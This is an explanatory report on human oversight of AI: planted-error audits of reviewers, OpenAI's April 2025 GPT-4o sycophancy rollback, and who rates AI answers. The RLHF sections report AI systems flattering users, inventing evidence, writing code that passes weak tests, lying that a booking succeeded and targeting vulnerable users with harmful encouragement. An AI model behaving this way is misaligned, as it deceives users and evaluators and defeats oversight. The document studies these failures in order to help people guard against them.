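Planting errors is the most direct test. An insurer could add a made-up claim that the software marks for denial even though the file clearly shows that the patient needed the treatment. A doctor who signs the denial has failed that item, however much review time the log records. The study in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command used this method.

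Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. To keep the test from doing harm, the insurer has to stop the made-up claim before it affects anyone's records or bills.

Airports have used the method for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener flags or clears the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. Screeners practise on threats they would otherwise almost never see, and their employer gets a continuous record of how many they catch.

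Authorities generally keep those scores secret, so most public figures come from tests in which undercover staff try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In US government tests, screeners missed 13% of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In 2006, according to USA Today, they missed about 75% of fake bombs and bomb parts in Los Angeles, 60% in Chicago and 20% in San Francisco. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts.

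These figures show that a checkpoint can employ trained people, run all day and still miss most of what a skilled tester brings through. Counting the bags screened per hour would not have revealed this. The figures don't show a trend, because the later tests covered body searches as well as X-rays. An investigator who knows the checkpoint's weak points will also get through more often than an ordinary smuggler.

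The false images have a weakness that matters for any audit, because people are more likely to miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

An auditor who plants many errors therefore makes the reviewer more alert than usual. On these figures, if one real case in a hundred is wrong and the auditor raises this to one in ten, the auditor will measure a catch rate of 84% when the everyday rate is 70%. Planting errors rarely avoids this problem but makes the audit slow. An insurer that doesn't mind the extra work could instead keep planting errors at the higher rate permanently, so that its doctors stay as alert as they were during the test.

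Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, and a company that writes its own can make them easy. An outside body should write them, replace them often and match their difficulty to mistakes the system has made. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer's score should also reflect how serious each error is. A doctor who catches nine wrongly refused blood tests and misses one wrongly refused cancer treatment shouldn't simply score 90%.

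### How many planted errors are enough?

If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 50%, but chance strongly affects the result of a test this small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 27% to 73%.

If the rule requires a catch rate of 80%, this reviewer has failed. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% would catch 10 or fewer out of 20 in only about one test in 385. If the rule requires 70%, the result is inconclusive. The auditor can't certify the reviewer, but 70% is inside the interval, so the auditor also can't rule out a competent reviewer who had a bad run.

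Certifying a reviewer takes more evidence than failing one, because the whole interval has to lie above the required rate. The table gives the score a reviewer needs for an auditor to conclude that their true catch rate is above 70%, and the chance that a reviewer whose true rate is 80% will reach that score.

| Planted errors | Score needed | Chance that an 80% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 7% |
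| 50 | 42 | 31% |
| 100 | 80 | 56% |

With 20 planted errors, 93% of these good reviewers would fail to qualify, and with 100, almost half still would. If a doctor reviews 60 claims a day and one in a hundred contains a planted error, it takes about eight months to reach 100 planted errors.

An auditor can get an answer sooner by testing the whole department instead of one doctor. If twenty doctors each see five planted errors at the same rate, the auditor has 100 results in under two weeks. Those results can show whether the insurer's review process works, which is what a regulator most needs to know, but five results are very weak evidence about any one doctor and would be a poor basis for firing someone.

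The test must also include correct recommendations, or a doctor could score 100% by rejecting everything the software suggests. An audit should report both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

### Watching the reviewers

If managers use this surveillance to decide whom to promote or dismiss, reviewers will protect their scores, for example by passing difficult cases to a colleague. Some employers already monitor reviewers closely but count only how fast they work, as with Cigna's scorecards. Measuring what reviewers catch could even help them, because it gives a careful doctor evidence to justify a low case count.

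In a fair system, reviewers would know that some cases contain planted errors, but not which ones. The insurer would use individual results mainly to decide who needs rest or training, and would give regulators results for the whole department. Regulators should also see the workload, so they can tell a careless reviewer from one who had no time.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

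Auditors can test reviewers with planted errors only if people agree on the right answer, and in insurance they often don't. Cigna's doctor and the outside reviewer disagreed about whether van Terheyden's blood test was necessary. Langer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with fairness, because a system can't satisfy all of its several definitions at once. A reviewer could fail a fairness test just because the auditor prefers a different definition.

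One solution is to show each test case to a panel of independent doctors first and plant only those on which they agree. The catch rate then measures how often reviewers catch clear mistakes. If the panel agrees on 70 of 100 cases, the audit can't score anyone on the other 30, although those may be the cases in which a patient most needs a doctor's judgement. An auditor can still check whether the doctor in those cases read the file, asked for missing information and gave a reason that fits the patient. Cigna's demand for an earlier record of the deficiency would probably fail that last check.

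### Standards that don't exist yet

Companies could plan for such audits more easily if a technical standard described them. In 2025, Langer and colleagues named two standards in preparation. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a Trustworthiness Framework to support the AI Act, and the international bodies ISO and IEC had a committee draft on human oversight, numbered 42105. The European framework was still overdue in October 2026. The international document is intended as guidance, and following it would give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the Act only if the EU adopted the document as a harmonised standard.

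The drafters could easily produce another checklist, because agreeing that reviewers need training is much easier than agreeing on how many mistakes they may miss. They could avoid choosing one catch rate for every industry by requiring each company to state the rate it relies on, test it with errors an outsider has planted, and publish the result with its confidence interval. If a company claimed its reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, but reported that they caught 10 out of 20 in the test, it would have to change the process or stop making the claim.

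## Training on user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a developer trains an AI system on users' ratings, a careless or flattered rater can affect the answers that everyone gets afterwards, whereas a doctor who signs an insurance denial without reading the file harms one patient. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT. Within days it withdrew the new version, which had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended more to tell people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

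### From a rating to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on human judgements, starts by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. For example, suppose a man pastes an angry email to his manager into a chatbot and asks whether to send it. One answer praises his courage and tells him to send it. The other points out that he can't prove the accusation in his second paragraph and suggests waiting until morning.

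People can't rate every answer that a chatbot produces during training, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because the difference is the same. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the best fit scores it higher than the other answer by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

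The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. In theory, the best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally flattered the man 30% of the time.

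| Penalty β | Chance of the flattering answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

When the penalty is weak, a 60–40 split among raters produces a model that almost always does what the majority preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this kind of amplification from the comparison data, through a biased reward, to the trained model's behaviour.

The reward model doesn't record why raters chose response A. Some may have liked its clear writing and others its praise, and training can reinforce both.

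A thumbs-up contains even less information than a comparison, because the user has seen only one answer. The man may press it because the advice was good or because he enjoyed being called brave. He also presses it before he knows how his manager will react.

### The new signal in GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it.

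The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals, but a hypothetical case shows how giving more weight to thumbs ratings can make a chatbot flatter users. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.4 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, so the chatbot learns to flatter even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

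In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more cautious in the second account, where it called its diagnosis an early assessment, said that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and added that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI repeated the training without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed.

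### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B result was weak evidence that the update was good for users.

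None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

Some expert testers were concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

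OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' judgments, even though the test was less independent evidence. Users in the test were reacting to answers to their own questions, while the testers were judging the model against OpenAI's principles for how it should behave. However, the testers hadn't identified sycophancy, so their warning wasn't precise.

### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

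OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

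According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

After-the-fact review worked quickly in this case, partly because users noticed the change and complained. They might never have complained about a model that became slightly more flattering with each update. Even after restoring the old version, OpenAI couldn't take back the advice people had already received.

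OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. This last promise matters most, because following it would probably have stopped the April update. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether to block a launch, or how strong the testers' doubts would have to be.

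### When the judge can't check the answer

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so the effect of human ratings can't be isolated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes it more convincing without making it more correct. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then compared how people judged the models' work before and after training.

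For the reading task, 35 experienced evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could consult the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

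After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but its correctness barely improved. The evaluators also accepted many more wrong answers.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
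| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked about as hard on the trained models' output, using the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained programming model. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators also tended to write only a few simple tests. After training, it wrote less readable code that passed those tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less.

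Later work casts serious doubt on the size of these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training software had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. In about 87% of the reading examples, the chatbot didn't receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of it. So the chatbot had little chance of becoming more accurate, and the reward model could only score its arguments on whether they sounded good.

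When they gave both models the whole story and switched to a newer chatbot, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer chatbot but went back to shortened stories, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the original result depends on details of the set-up.

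The re-examination has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models in the table and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but didn't rerun the experiment. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often have limited information.

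The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Together, the two papers support the narrower conclusion that training for approval is most dangerous when the judge can't see the evidence. Chatbot users are often in that position because they ask about things they don't know. A patient who asks what a blood test means can tell whether the answer is clear and reassuring, but may not be able to tell whether it's right.

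### Learning which users to flatter

Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings. The ratings are free and arrive continuously, and a product that users like makes more money. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could go wrong. They had language models play the users and rate a chatbot, then trained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

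In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another set, users asked a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some rated encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the basic version of the experiment, the background information implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without that clue.

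Targeting the users who reward harmful advice is worse than general flattery because it is much harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity use the same questions for every model and include no such users. On these tests, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than it had before training. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice, but 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 10 million people.

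The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have mistaken it for a solution. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

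The experiments used small models and simulated users, in scenarios the researchers chose because they expected problems. The results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Real users may be less predictable than simulated ones, and so harder to exploit. But commercial models are more capable and may have much more information about each user, especially if they have access to earlier conversations.

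### Why people rate flattery highly

Real people do seem to prefer sycophantic advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy was common well beyond the April update. The 11 leading models tested, which came from several companies and included GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

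In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions, and half to one that didn't. After eight rounds, the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the second group did, on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

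Even so, across three experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts, people were also more willing to use the sycophantic version again. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest", so many may have believed they were rewarding good advice. Asking users to rate more carefully is unlikely to correct that belief.

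In one experiment, some participants were told that a human had written the answer and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. This is another reason to doubt that New York's reminders that a chatbot isn't human will do much to protect users.

The study measured only what people said they would do after a single interaction, and all the participants were in the United States. It also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral version, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect annoyance at criticism. A reward model trained on those ratings would still learn from that annoyance.

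### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations by whether they could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential.

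Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting someone's beliefs by agreeing with what the person already thought. For example, it agreed with some users who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

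Sharma and colleagues also found that, among the conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test, even a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

This is the most direct evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem. The classifier mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next. People who press the rating buttons may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to hand over a decision, which isn't always bad for them. A parent who asks for a week's dinner plan loses nothing important, though someone who sends a partner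 a break-up message written entirely by an AI may lose something that matters.

### Can more feedback weaken oversight?

Feedback works as oversight only if the rater's judgement is independent of the system being rated. Training for high ratings reinforces anything that raises them, including changes in the rater. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the AI more after it endorsed their actions, so they would probably examine its next answer less critically. Their ratings could then train an even more agreeable version. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". None of these studies followed real users through several model generations, so the strength of this loop is unknown.

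Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If 60% of people prefer the flattering answer, 1,000 comparisons will estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, and 100,000 will estimate it to within about 0.3. The extra data gives the reward model a more precise estimate of the preference for flattery, but doesn't train it to score candid answers higher. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't express everything the rater cares about.

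That claim goes too far if it means that every kind of preference data must fail in the same way, since raters with more time or evidence may choose differently. The paper argues for training on negative constraints, which specify what an answer must not do, instead of positive preferences. This makes some sense, and OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can reject an answer because it is honest. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, simulated travellers gave bad ratings to a chatbot that truthfully reported a failed booking.

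A law that only required AI systems to keep learning from human feedback would not have prevented the April update, because OpenAI increased its use of human feedback by adding the thumbs signal. A law meant to prevent similar updates would have to specify what people judge, what they can see when they judge it, and what the company does with their answers.

### Expert raters

Paid experts have an important advantage over users as raters because they aren't asking about their own lives. An expert who reads the angry email has no particular wish to hear that sending it would be brave. Williams and colleagues add that a model in training usually knows nothing about the person rating it, so it can't tailor its flattery to them. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

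Expertise doesn't help much without time and evidence. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced, but they had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read. A developer might get more from paying for 1,000 careful judgements than 10,000 hurried ones, at least on questions where the right answer is hard to see. Experts can also miss the same problems as each other, or differ from the people who will use the system, so their ratings can't fully replace those of users.

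### Ratings after the consequences are known

Another solution is to ask for the rating later. A week after sending the email, the man knows whether his manager apologised or fired him, so he can judge the advice better. OpenAI promised something similar in its first account of the update, saying it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This should work best when the user can see the result and recognise it as a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found people who sent messages written by Claude and soon regretted it, some of whom said the words weren't their own. But most of those who adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed no regret. If a chatbot persuades a man that his sister is plotting against him and he stops speaking to her, he may still rate the advice highly a year later.

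Missing answers can also bias the results. Suppose 1,000 people send an angry email on a chatbot's advice and 300 regret it. In a follow-up survey, 15% of the satisfied people respond but only 5% of those with regrets do, perhaps because they have stopped using the chatbot. The company receives 105 good ratings and 15 bad ones, and would conclude that 12.5% of people regretted following the advice, when the true figure is 30%. Offering everyone a small payment to respond might reduce this bias.

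Later ratings also take longer to collect and are harder to connect to one answer among the hundreds a person may have read. They still leave an incentive to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training models for results over longer periods, because a model could then learn to influence what people think of its advice afterwards.

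### Tests kept out of training

The most reliable safeguard is probably to keep some human judgements out of training and use them only to decide whether a model is fit for release. The model then can't learn from those judgements how to please the people making them. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of this kind before release, including measurements of how often a model endorses users' actions.

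Some tests for sycophancy don't need an agreed right answer. A tester could describe the same dispute between an employee and his manager to the chatbot twice, once as each person, asking each time who is right. If the chatbot sides with the writer in 80% of these conversations, it must have told both people they were right in at least 60% of the disputes. Tests should also include users with different backgrounds and vulnerabilities, because a chatbot may behave badly only with a small group.

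A test can lose its independence if the developer uses it to choose which version to release, even if the developer never trains on it. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a sycophantic model, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the company will want to release that one. It should retest the version it chooses with new questions, ideally written by an outside body. Whoever runs the test also needs the authority to delay a release. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users in its A/B test had liked it.

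## Who the raters are: PRISM and later studies

A law could require an AI system to keep learning from human feedback without specifying whose. A developer could then comply by hiring forty raters, or by using whatever ratings its customers volunteer. That choice affects everyone who uses the system and some people who don't, such as job applicants whose employer uses a chatbot to compare them.

### Forty contractors

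OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI tested applicants on how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. It was therefore partly selecting people who already shared its researchers' judgement.

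Only some of the contractors answered a survey about their background. Of those who did, about three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans made up 17%.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they had chosen between two answers at random, they would have agreed half the time. The 73% could mean that the contractors split 84 to 16 on every question, perhaps because a minority consistently wanted something different. It could also mean that they all agreed on 45% of the questions and guessed on the rest. OpenAI couldn't easily tell which, because it collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons.

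OpenAI's researchers and customers also influenced the result. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The paper discusses the question "Who are we aligning to?" without claiming that any of these groups was the right one.

A few people can also supply much of a larger team's data. *WebGPT* (2021) was an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, and five of its 56 contractors supplied about half the data. The work increasingly requires specialists in subjects such as chemistry, but AFP reports that the researcher Antonio Casilli found most data labellers are still aged 18 to 30 and live in low-wage countries.

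### What 1,500 people did for PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the choice of raters matters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched samples from the UK and the US to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies to find people elsewhere. All the participants spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were still overrepresented.

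Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. Each then had up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

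Because PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, researchers can calculate how the results would change with different raters. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings also depended on the subject, and a model called Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in open conversation.

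Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. Nationality also only roughly predicts what a person wants. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who asked nearly identical questions preferred different answers.

### Letting one group choose for everyone

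Kirk and colleagues then simulated a decision developers face, in which some people's ratings determine which model everyone gets. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative samples, and groups of 100 with only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group chose its favourite model, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everybody else.

Small groups were more likely to make a poor choice. In the US sample, groups of men chose models that suited the population less well than the models mixed groups chose. Groups of white people chose models that appeared to suit the population as a whole better than the models representative groups chose, but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

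Even the most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants usually preferred another model. The models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so these rankings are out of date, though people probably still disagree about which models they prefer.

### Answers that nobody offers

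Raters can only choose among the answers they see. A bereaved person might want a chatbot to mention their faith, but if all four answers are secular, they have to pick the one they dislike least. The developer then records that choice as a preference for secular advice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers picked three of the answers to express different values and took the fourth from Meta's Llama model. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical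 security to self-expression.

People's preferences varied widely in every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, whose English answers were almost all secular and in favour of self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of people's preferences, which suggests that in ordinary rating exercises, many people never see an answer they would have chosen. People whose preferences fell outside that range may still like the models, because they may care more about accuracy or clear writing. The figure also leaves out the times when participants chose Llama's answer, and it relies on an AI judge to classify the models' answers.

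Developers usually create the options by having a model answer the same prompt several times independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely.

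Training on independently written answers hardly moved a model towards the values the researchers had chosen, even when the answers came from PRISM's 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked one model for varied sets of answers, models fine-tuned on those sets expressed the chosen values better than the original model did in about 70–90% of comparisons.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. OpenAI mostly couldn't do this with InstructGPT.

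### Whose opinions current models reflect

Newer models still suit some groups better than others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people judge frontier models' answers to 200 political prompts. Every model except Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, got more approval on average from liberals than from conservatives. On a few issues, though, most models leaned conservative.

A model's apparent politics also depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models with Swiss parties. Most models were closest to the left on Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, but most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right on 48 real referendums. The leading models of different companies agreed with each other on 92% of Smartvote answers, compared with 89% for politicians within the same party. A user who dislikes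 one chatbot's views may gain little by switching to another.

Social group matters as well as nationality. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that models fit the values of some social groups better than others across 30 European countries. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models differed in how closely they matched public opinion but tended to favour the same groups.

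These studies can't show how much of the pattern comes from the raters. The text a model learns from and its developer's rules also shape its opinions, so replacing the raters might change those opinions less than the raters' critics hope.

### When the rater is a machine

Some of the judgements that developers buy as human feedback may come from AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two recruitment sites and looked for signs that participants had used a language model. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, so the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The survey didn't ask people to rate AI answers, but raters paid by the task have the same reason to save time.

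Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, but a fifth of raters let a chatbot choose, and it always picks A. The measured share rises to 68% (0.8 × 60% + 20%). If most chatbots tend to pick the same kinds of answers, developers then train the next model on that tendency as if it were a human preference.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes precautions such as prohibiting AI use, blocking browser agents and flagging people who copy the text. These can't stop someone from reading the question to a chatbot on their phone.

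A developer might instead deliberately simulate the public with AI, which two reports for the Pew Research Center advise against. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI stand-ins exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. According to *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), they are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

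Other results are more encouraging, depending on the task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), two recent Claude models estimated percentages for each group and correctly predicted the direction of about 79–83% of the differences between groups. When models played individual citizens in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), all six got the direction right in fewer than half of 110 comparisons. Group percentage estimates could help a developer decide which groups to consult, but they are a poor substitute for consulting them.

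### Why more raters don't settle a disagreement

When 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the reward model scores A about 0.41 higher than B, no matter how many people rate them. Strong training on that reward then leads the AI to give A to nearly everyone, including the 40% who preferred B.

If the system can't tell users apart and everyone cares equally, giving everyone A is still the best policy, since it satisfies 60% of people. Giving A to a random 60% and B to the rest would satisfy only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But people often don't care equally, and comparisons don't record how much they care.

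*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admission. Wealthier students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of students are wealthier and each lose 1 point of benefit from a paragraph about the grants, while the poorer 20% each gain 20. The average student gains 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% prefer the answer without the paragraph, so training removes it.

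Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income hidden context because it affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. More raters help if disagreement is only random error that affects every answer in the same way.

They also prove that standard training instead ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

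Suppose a chatbot can give a grieving person secular, mixed or religious advice. Sixty percent of the raters rank secular advice first, mixed second and religious third. The other 40% rank mixed first, religious second and secular third.

| Advice | Preferred to secular | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to religious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
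| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

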